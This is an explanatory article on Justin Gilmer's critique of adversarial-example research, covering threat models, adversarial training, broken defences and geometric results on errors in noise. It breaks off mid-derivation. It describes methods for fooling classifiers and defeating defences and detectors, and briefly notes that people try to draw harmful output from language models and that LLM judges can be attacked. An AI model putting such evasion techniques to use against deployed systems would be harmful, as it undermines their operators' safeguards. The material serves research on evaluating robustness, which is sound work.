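# Justin Gilmer on adversarial examples: realistic threat models and robustness to distribution shift

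## Adversarial examples and how defences were judged in 2018

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, the attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that had recognised the picture correctly now labels it an ostrich. After this effect was reported in 2013, researchers published many papers on how to defend models against it, and often presented the defences as a contribution to security.

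Between 2018 and 2020, Justin Gilmer, a mathematician then at Google Brain (one of Google's AI research groups), and various co-authors argued that research on defences against adversarial examples was measuring the wrong thing. In their view, resistance to tiny input changes matches no realistic attack and is weak evidence that a model is reliable. They thought researchers would do better to study how models perform on data that differ from their training data. They were criticising a particular way of scoring defences that had become nearly universal by 2018.

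### The 2013 finding

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and puts out a label. During training, a loss function scores how wrong its answers are, and an optimiser nudges the network's internal weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned the same machinery on the picture. They held the weights fixed and looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make the classifier $f$ give a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

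$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The exact problem is hard, so they solved it approximately. The approximation worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They got AlexNet, a well-known network for recognising objects in photographs, to label altered versions of randomly chosen pictures as "ostrich" every time, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

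Random noise does far less harm than tailored changes of the same size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. The tailored images also fooled other networks some of the time. Those built against a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise caused it no errors. Some even fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, so overfitting by one model could not fully explain the errors. Szegedy and colleagues pictured the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling near an image would hardly ever hit, but Gilmer disputed this picture in his later geometric work.

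Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper, coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write it. By the time of his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), he wanted the term to cover any input designed to cause a mistake, including his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Most of the defence literature still used it only for small changes to images the model handled correctly. Goodfellow also credits Battista Biggio's group with finding gradient-based attacks at about the same time and publishing them earlier in 2013. He says the field had not cared sooner because, until about then, image models made so many ordinary mistakes that a contrived one was not interesting.

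### The ball and the score

To compare defences, researchers needed a rule about which changes to an image count. The usual rule allows any change $\delta$ that keeps the image within an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original test image, meaning that the $\ell_p$ norm of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this lets the attacker move every value at once by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. Each image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values.

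*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the ball as an easy source of labels, a reason that had little to do with what people can see. Nobody can hand-label every possible image, but if a picture shows a cat, then pictures close enough to it also show a cat, so a computer can check the model's answers on them without human help. Goodfellow later called the result a toy game for basic research, and said that $\varepsilon$ should be as large as it can be without changing the class.

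The choice of norm matters for this purpose. In his MNIST example, a 4 and a 9 lie 2.83 apart in $\ell_2$, while a 4 and a noisy copy of itself lie 4.8 apart, so an $\ell_2$ ball big enough to hold the noisy 4 could also hold a 9. In $\ell_\infty$, the noisy copy is 0.3 away, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s).

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, inferred a common set of "standard rules" from well over fifty defence papers. The attacker receives a random image $x$ with true label $y$ and may add any change inside the ball. With $L$ for the model's loss, the attacker looks for

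$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta, y)$$

and the score of the defence is the probability that this change fools the model:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\,f(x+\delta_{adv}) \neq y\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of test images, and the score in this form is an error rate. Papers usually report its complement, accuracy under attack, and call it robustness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define robustness without mentioning an attack. Let the error set $E$ be the set of inputs the model gets wrong, and $d(x,E)$ the distance from $x$ to the nearest of them. Then $\ell_p$ robustness is $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}[d(x,E) > \varepsilon]$, the share of images with no error within distance $\varepsilon$. Both measures are averages over images that are drawn from $p$ rather than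 chosen by the attacker.

In practice, attackers search for $\delta_{adv}$ by following the gradient of the loss. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

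### Training against the attack

The defence that held up best puts this search inside the training loop. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but their search was too slow for regular use, and the fast single-step attack of 2014 made the idea practical. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote it as one optimisation problem over the weights $\theta$. For $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ it comes to

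$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, with $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on attacked images instead of clean ones, and the attacks must be recomputed as the weights change. For CIFAR-10, the attack took seven gradient steps inside a ball of radius eight pixel levels.

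The resulting network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Ordinary training brought the same architecture to 95.2% on clean images, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Results on MNIST were much better, at 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, even though the attack was allowed a far larger ball of radius 0.3.

The CIFAR-10 results also show how much measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. Under the same perturbation limit, the same network kept 56.1% accuracy against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on true robustness, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is.

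### Why reported scores kept falling

Computing the exact score would remove the doubt, but it is infeasible for networks of realistic size. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Each unit in such a network passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so a naive check of $n$ units has to consider up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off. The Reluplex algorithm avoids much of that work, and Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Those networks had 300 such units each, ten times more than earlier methods could handle.

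So defence papers reported where an attack had failed to find an error. An attack can fail because the ball contains no error or because the search got stuck, and three papers showed how often the search had got stuck.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their three new attacks succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined by writing an attack objective to suit each one.

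In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradient that the attack follows, without removing the model's errors. For example, a defence might clean up each image with a step that has no usable derivative. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can run that step normally in the forward pass and treat it as having no effect when computing the gradient, which is then accurate enough to follow. With this and two related techniques, the researchers broke six of the defences completely and one in part. Four of the seven had been tested on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255, and their accuracy there fell to between 0% and 9%, leaving aside any added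 adversarial training.

By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences that were weaker than first reported, a pattern they called a cycle of falsification. They also described "hardness inversion", in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This points to a faulty test, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. Computing a defence's exact score is NP-hard, so they did not expect the problem of evaluating defences ever to be fully solved.

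That last step is only loosely supported. NP-hardness describes the worst case, whereas the 18 defences failed because their original tests had used attacks that were too weak or ill-suited to the defence. Adversarial training held up under the same re-examination. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, so a careful evaluation could evidently give a stable number. But many recent evaluations had been unreliable, and a reader in 2018 who saw a new defence with a high score had no quick way to tell whether it had been tested carefully.

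### Test sets, shifted data and random corruption

Most of machine learning relies on a score that is much easier to obtain. Researchers draw training and test examples independently from the same source, an arrangement called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), and count the errors on the test examples. Goodfellow points out that an attacker can break both parts of this assumption. The data are no longer identically distributed if the attacker sends unusual inputs, and no longer independent if the attacker finds one input that the model gets wrong and sends it repeatedly.

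The first half also fails when there is no attacker. Benchmark photographs tend to be tidy and well framed, while people with phones take pictures of apples in mesh bags. Any such difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is a distribution shift. Corruption robustness measures how well a model handles one artificial kind of shift. Researchers randomly alter clean test images with noise, blur, fog or similar changes, and count how many the model still gets right. In the notation of Ford and colleagues, if $q$ is the distribution of corrupted images, corruption robustness is $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}[x \notin E]$. This definition assumes that the corruption leaves the correct label unchanged, as the definition based on the ball does for small changes.

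The error set $E$ is the same as before. $\ell_p$ robustness depends on the distance to the nearest error, and the search for that error may fail. Corruption robustness depends on how often a random draw lands on an error, which can be estimated by drawing samples and counting the errors.

### Gilmer and the works in question

Gilmer took a PhD in theoretical mathematics at Rutgers University, where he worked with Michael Saks, and then joined the first intake of Google's Brain Residency, according to a 2019 speaker biography from a deep-learning course at Berkeley. By 2019 he was a research scientist at Google Brain. His entry in an online database of computer-science authors lists at least 40 papers between 2015 and 2024. The earliest are about Boolean functions and random graphs. From 2021, most of the titles are about why training becomes unstable and how to choose and tune optimisers.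 The last paper listed on robustness is *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which came out as a preprint in 2020 and at a conference in 2021.

He developed the position with others. Goodfellow co-wrote two of the papers below, and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break all 18 defences, co-wrote another.

- **January 2018:** *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, on a toy problem with two concentric spheres; with Luke Metz, Fartash Faghri, Samuel Schoenholz, Maithra Raghu, Martin Wattenberg and Ian Goodfellow.
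- **July 2018:** *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, the security argument; with Ryan Adams, Ian Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl.
- **January 2019:** *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, the geometric argument for real image models; with Nicolas Ford, Nicholas Carlini and Ekin Cubuk.
- **June 2019:** *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), on robustness at different image frequencies; with Yin, Lopes, Shlens and Cubuk.
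- **June 2019:** *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of corrupted digits; with Norman Mu.
- **2019:** a comment in the online journal Distill, urging a broader meaning for "robustness"; with Dan Hendrycks.
- **Early 2020:** a talk at Stanford University.
- **2020:** Gilmer's keynote at the Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.
- **2020:** *The Many Faces of Robustness*, on several kinds of distribution shift; with Dan Hendrycks and others.

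## The security argument: what real attackers can do

If a defence is meant to make a system more secure, the rules for testing it should describe someone who might attack that system. Gilmer and colleagues treated the standard rules as a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and looked for a real attacker who fits them. They criticised defence papers that claim a security benefit. They did not object to studying small perturbations for other reasons, or to older research on spam, malware and network intrusion that considered real attackers.

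A threat model in their scheme specifies whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or any error will do, and whether the attacker can inspect the model's internals (a white-box attack) or only submit inputs and see the answers (a black-box attack). It also specifies who moves first. An attacker who settles on a method before the defender builds the model produces a fixed kind of input, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. The standard rules make the defender move first, which is much harder for the defender. Most of the argument, though, concerns the attacker's action space, meaning the inputs the attacker can submit.

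### Five action spaces

The most restrictive action space is the *indistinguishable perturbation*. The attacker receives a random example and may change it only in ways that a person comparing it with the original could not detect. This action space most closely matches the standard rules.

In a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker also starts from a given example, but can make obvious changes as long as the content survives. For example, people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches have to get past a system that compares streams with the original. They crop the picture, add a large background or film a television screen, and viewers tolerate this because they want to see the fight. Similarly, someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person can change almost anything else in the image as long as the victim stays recognisable.

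An attacker limited to *non-suspicious input* has no starting image and may submit anything a human observer would take for real. Suppose a group banned from a site wants to get any one of its members past the face-recognition cameras. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they watch for covered faces and odd behaviour. The group may use any disguise that looks like an ordinary face.

*Content-constrained input* has to carry some payload. Email spammers must deliver their advertisement, and some draw it as an image from scratch to get past text filters. Malware has to run and do its damage, but its author can otherwise rewrite the code freely. *Unconstrained input* does not need a payload. For example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera.

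In 2018, Gilmer and four colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need to keep an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps, since it gives the attacker deniability and may delay detection. But an attacker who can't find a subtle change that works can use a cruder one, or start from a different image. The researchers called their own scenarios sketches and allowed that a realistic case might still turn up, but their result leaves the burden of finding one on whoever claims the security benefit.

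### Pixel distance and perception

Even if an attacker did need to go unnoticed, the $\ell_p$ ball would be a poor description of the changes available to them. Hardly anyone would notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel. But at a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes some pixel values from 0 to 1. This is the largest possible $\ell_\infty$ change, about 32 times the common limit of 8/255, so the ball excludes the shifted image.

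Increasing $\varepsilon$ does not fix this. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures that all lie at the same $\ell_2$ distance from one reference image but differ greatly in how altered they look. As the ball grows, it includes obviously damaged images along with subtly changed ones. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to, which no distance between two images can capture.

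### The stop sign

Defence papers often motivate their work with an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash has no reason to keep the changes tiny, and one well-known physical demonstration used clearly visible alterations. That demonstration also took considerable effort and expertise, whereas someone who knows nothing about machine learning can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works every time, in any light and from any angle.

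Self-driving cars already have to cope with missing and misleading signs. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted that a designer should want a detector that resists imperceptible changes but does worse on ordinary signs. A subtle alteration could still be more useful to an attacker, because it might stay up for weeks, while people will soon notice a fallen sign. But this only matters if the attacker has a motive, and even researchers who defend the standard rules have noted that few people stand to gain financially from harming self-driving cars.

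Other stock examples have similar problems. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can buy a clear spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate, so human reviewers can't read it either. A forger who gets a cash machine to misread the amount on a cheque only makes it more likely that the bank will reverse the payment, because the image won't match what the teller sees.

### The test set attack

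The simplest attack on a classifier is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed misclassified some clean test images, so all were vulnerable to this attack. The researchers cite eleven papers whose defences raised the error rate on clean images, making those models easier to attack this way than undefended ones.

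On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network has an error rate of 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary one, so an attacker who submits random test images will need about 8 attempts on average to find an error in the adversarially trained network and about 21 in the ordinary one.

People do attack models this way. *Not Hotdog* was a popular phone app that judged whether a picture showed a hot dog, and users posted on Twitter the things that fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Trying several random changes to an image takes slightly more effort and works even better. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software blogger's commentary on the argument, quotes a finding that the worst of ten random shifts and rotations cut accuracy by 26% on MNIST, 72% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on the large photograph collection ImageNet.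 The blogger advised worrying first about internet trolls "trying all sorts of stupid things to see what happens".

Gilmer and colleagues concluded from this that a defence which raises test error should be presumed to make a system less secure. That holds for an attacker who guesses, but an attacker who can follow the gradient will beat an undefended network at nearly the first attempt, and adversarial training helps against that kind of attack. The presumption therefore depends on who is attacking, and one of the paper's authors disagreed with the others on this point.

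### Outside the ball on MNIST

Gilmer and colleagues tested how far protection inside the ball carries over to a looser action space. They took the strongest defence then available for MNIST, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and treated it as a stand-in for a filter against prohibited images. The attacker had to keep the digit legible but could otherwise change the image in any way.

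They defined the foreground as every pixel within two steps (counted horizontally and vertically) of a bright pixel, meaning one with a value above 0.7, and let the attack change all the other pixels freely. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network or its training data, and the median number of attempts before an error was 6.

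They did not find the first result surprising, since the designers had built the defence only for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. But the result also shows that a somewhat larger ball would not cover such cases. The altered images are so far from the originals, in every $\ell_p$ norm, that a ball big enough to include them would also include other digits. If a model gave the same answer throughout a ball containing both a 3 and an 8, it would get at least one of them wrong.

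For security work, Gilmer and his coauthors recommended starting from an attack that people already carry out. They praised a spam filter built to withstand deliberate misspellings, a common trick at the time. The filter was imperfect, but it addressed a real problem. They also noted that the best fix may lie outside the classifier. For example, a voice assistant can announce every command it receives so that users notice hidden ones.

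### Goodfellow's dissent and the 7.1% case

The paper by Gilmer and colleagues includes a dissent by Ian Goodfellow, one of its five authors. The others held that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume mostly doesn't matter. The single-step gradient attack turns each image into one altered image, and together these altered images fill no volume. Yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability, and the attacker knows how to compute them. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and transferable from one model to another.

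In his own lecture, Goodfellow said that between two models with the same volume of errors, he would prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong, or whose mistakes are worth less to an attacker, or that has some randomness so that it does not repeat the same mistake on the same input. Test error does not measure these differences.

He also thought it unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is never present or that one always is. Suppose a fraction $q$ of inputs come from an attacker. A model's overall accuracy is then

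$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{attack}}$$

and a defence that costs $c$ points of clean accuracy and gains $g$ points under attack pays for itself once $q > c/(c+g)$.

His example was adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) had proposed for ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. ALP adds a penalty to adversarial training when the network's raw class scores for an image differ from its scores for the attacked copy. They reported 72% accuracy on clean images and 27.9% under attack, against 0.7% under attack for an undefended network. The two networks break even when attackers supply $q = 7.1\%$ of inputs, and ALP looks like the better choice above that. This break-even point implies that the undefended network was about 74% accurate on clean images, so ALP lost roughly 2 points there to gain 27 under attack.

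In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the standard gradient attack for up to 1,000 steps. The original tests, which gave the 27.9% figure, had used at most ten. Accuracy dropped to 0.6%, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Undefended networks also score about 0% at this radius, so the defence gains nothing and loses 2 points, which no value of $q$ can justify. However, Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models that the inventors had released, and the inventors told them that the published figures came from other, unreleased models.

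Goodfellow had warned in June 2018, a month earlier, that a better attack could change the comparison. He had also noted that $q$ may depend on the model, because attackers may prefer weaker targets. His decision method is still sound, and it is more informative than always presuming against any loss of clean accuracy. But it requires a trustworthy figure for accuracy under attack and an estimate of how often attackers appear, and in 2018 designers often had neither.

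### The ball as a minimum test

The best case for the $\ell_p$ ball comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini, Athalye and seven colleagues, including Goodfellow and Aleksander Mądry. They called this threat model "highly limited", citing Gilmer's paper, but defended it as precise enough for researchers to disprove claims. They also argued that robustness inside the ball is almost certainly necessary for broader robustness, though it doesn't guarantee it.

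Mądry took a similar position in his lecture slides *Machine Learning*. He lists rotations and shifts alongside norm-bounded changes as possible attacks, and calls the choice of which to allow important, but sets it aside because he thinks we have to confront small norm-bounded changes in any case. His training formula also works for sets of allowed changes other than a norm ball. When the allowed changes are shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees, the slides report 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

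The claim that security requires robustness to tiny changes is true almost by definition for some attackers. Anyone who can make every content-preserving change to a digital image can also make the tiny ones, so a model that fails on tiny changes is vulnerable to that attacker. The claim is less convincing for a thief holding a mask up to a phone, who can't control individual pixel values.

Carlini and colleagues also gave reasons for worst-case testing that have nothing to do with attackers. A system that fails once in a billion uses will pass a million random tests more than 99.9% of the time, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from one that never fails, but a determined search for errors might. They also saw a scientific use, because small perturbations expose a huge gap between people and models that otherwise perform about equally well.

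A minimum test is a good starting point only if passing it brings you closer to the real goal, and the early evidence on that was discouraging. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would win the toy game and also do well on inputs that are hard to score. He called the outcome disappointing because the best results came from training directly on the score, and the defences did not work outside the ball. The MNIST result is an example.

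### A contest without the ball

In September 2018, two months after Gilmer's paper, Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any picture, including photographs, 3D renderings and composites. The contest set no limit on how far a picture could differ from an existing image. Instead, an attack would count only if human judges agreed unanimously on what the picture showed.

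In the contest described in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), a defending model could decline to answer when unsure, but it had to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of clean images. A single confident mistake would break the defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Brown and Olsson said they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so they excluded ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle.

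A warm-up came first, with fixed attacks that defenders knew in advance. According to the project's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a standard network scored 100% on clean images and 92.2% against shifts and rotations, but only 1.6% and 4.0% against two attacks on pixel values. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every test. According to the page, the organisers were then checking the entry and preparing the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's listing, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, so the full contest seems never to have begun.

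The perfect score is therefore little evidence of how a defense would do against an attacker who can choose any attack. The warm-up attacks were fixed before defenders submitted their entries, and Brown and colleagues had predicted that many entries would do well on those attacks and fail on others.

### What real attackers do

Direct evidence about attackers came later, and it mostly supports Gilmer's side. In 2023 Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry published a paper whose title begins *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites that finding for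 systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot see the models in these systems or freely query them, and the most practical attacks are simple blind changes to the traffic.

This shows only that no cases are known, and a successful attacker may leave no trace of the method. A model also isn't necessarily safe just because nobody computes gradients against it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses this objection by arguing that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, a gradient attack lets the defender quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker might find more slowly. The argument holds only where the attacker can make many attempts. A social media site that bans people after their first prohibited upload removes most of that opportunity.

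### Realistic threats that are hard to score

Researchers don't have to search for a motive with language models, because people do try to get harmful output from them and may type whatever they like to do it. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this more realistic setting is also harder to study. Researchers used to be able to check whether a change was inside the ball and whether the label was right, but "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker's options have no limit. They often ask another language model to judge the output, but that judge makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack.

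Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field is finally working on the right problem, and that the $\ell_p$ ball was only ever a simplified proxy. They agree that the ball was a proxy, citing Gilmer's paper for the point that robustness within it was necessary but not sufficient, but add that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers cannot make progress on a carefully limited one.

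That inference is weaker than it looks. On MNIST, success inside the ball did not carry over to other attacks, and failure inside it need not carry over either. Their complaint about measurement is harder to answer. Gilmer and his co-authors had already admitted that there is no obvious function for deciding whether a change preserves content, and had suggested testing on kinds of transformation held out of training as a partial substitute.

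The two groups largely agree on how to write papers. Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in each paper whether it is about real-world security or scientific understanding. They accept attacks on a loosely defined target in security work if the harm is clear and immediate, but they want work meant to advance understanding to use a formal problem on which others can check the result.

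## The geometric argument: errors in noise imply errors nearby

In *The Robustness Problem*, the slides for his 2020 talk at Stanford, Gilmer described adversarial examples as the "nearest error". On his account, if a model makes any errors at all, every input has a nearest one, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it is usually very close, even when errors are rare. Small adversarial perturbations then need no explanation beyond why the model makes errors. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets of error scattered among inputs that the model handles correctly.

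### Two concentric spheres

This idea is hard to test on photographs because nobody can write down the distribution they come from. In January 2018, Gilmer and colleagues created a task with a known distribution. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere the point came from. A model can achieve perfect accuracy just by comparing the point's distance from the centre with a cutoff.

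They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no errors. Then they searched for errors with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere. This kept the correct label the same and meant that every point they tried could have appeared in the data. The nearest error they found was, on average, 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

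These errors lay on the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce, whereas a popular explanation at the time was that adversarial examples lie off it. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors in the trained networks.

### Why rare errors are close to almost everything

Gilmer and colleagues explained the result with a theorem that holds for any model. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least 0.5 but below 1. Let $E$ be its error set there, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions,

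$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. The average distance to an error is at most a constant times $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, so at a fixed error rate, errors get closer as the dimension grows.

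The proof starts from a 1977 geometric result about caps, the pieces of a sphere that a flat plane cuts off. Among all error sets of a given size, a cap is the farthest from the other points on average, so it is the best arrangement of errors for a defender. Any one coordinate of a random point on the sphere approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in 500 dimensions a cap holding 1% of the sphere begins only about 0.10 from the plane through the centre. Most of the sphere's surface lies near that plane, and so near the cap.

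Lowering the error rate moves the cap away very slowly. At one error in ten million, the same calculation gives a distance of about 0.23, which is little more than double the earlier distance even though the error rate is 100,000 times lower.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for that rate. This is the evidence against scattered pockets of errors, which would leave random points closer to an error than a single cap of the same total size would. It also suggests that adversarial examples have no feature that distinguishes them as a class, which would explain why detectors for them kept failing.

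Images are not spread evenly over a sphere, however, and Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST to show that the theorem does not apply to them directly. Digit images vary far more in some directions than in others. The researchers took the direction of greatest variation and treated the 1% of images farthest along it as errors. The average distance to this error set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% test error had errors at an average distance of about 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the test error, 1.4%, but its errors were almost four times as far away, at an average distance of about 5.0. On MNIST, test error on clean images therefore does not by itself force errors to be close. A recent book on deep-learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry rather than a proof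 that robustness on real images is impossible.

### A flat boundary in Gaussian noise

Ford and colleagues replaced clean test images with a distribution they knew exactly. They took an image $x_0$ that the model gets right and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ pixel values. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution centered at $x_0$, whatever the image shows.

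Suppose first that the model is linear, so a flat boundary at distance $d$ from $x_0$ separates correct answers from errors. Only the part of the noise pointing straight at the boundary matters. In any single direction, that part has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. The model errs when it exceeds $d$, so the error rate $\mu$ in noise is

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

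For error rates below one half, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative and the distance comes out positive.

For a linear model with a 1% error rate under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$ from the original image. The noisy images are much farther away, because the noise adds up over all $n$ pixel values to a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For CIFAR-10, where $n = 3{,}072$, that length is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of only about 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than a typical noisy copy. The gap widens with larger images. In an example from Gilmer's talk, a 1% error rate on random changes of length 79 implies an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.5.

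### How closely image models follow the formula

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real models depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a model erred on 1% of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They tested ordinary and noise-trained models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

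Most of the results lay close to the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained model departed from it most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. For the other models, adversarial examples were about as close as one would expect from their error rates in noise, so strange features of the decision boundary aren't needed to explain them.

This finding is about typical images, because each point in the published plot is the median of 50 images. The attack also could not search beyond a distance of 1, so the plot does not show how well the formula holds for the most robust cases. Individual images can differ a good deal. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", and the formula predicted that the nearest error with that label would be at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but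 an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle error.

### Noisy images and clean images

For noisy images, Ford and colleagues did not have to assume a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, covers error sets of any shape. If a random noisy copy $x$ lands in $E$ with probability $\mu$, then

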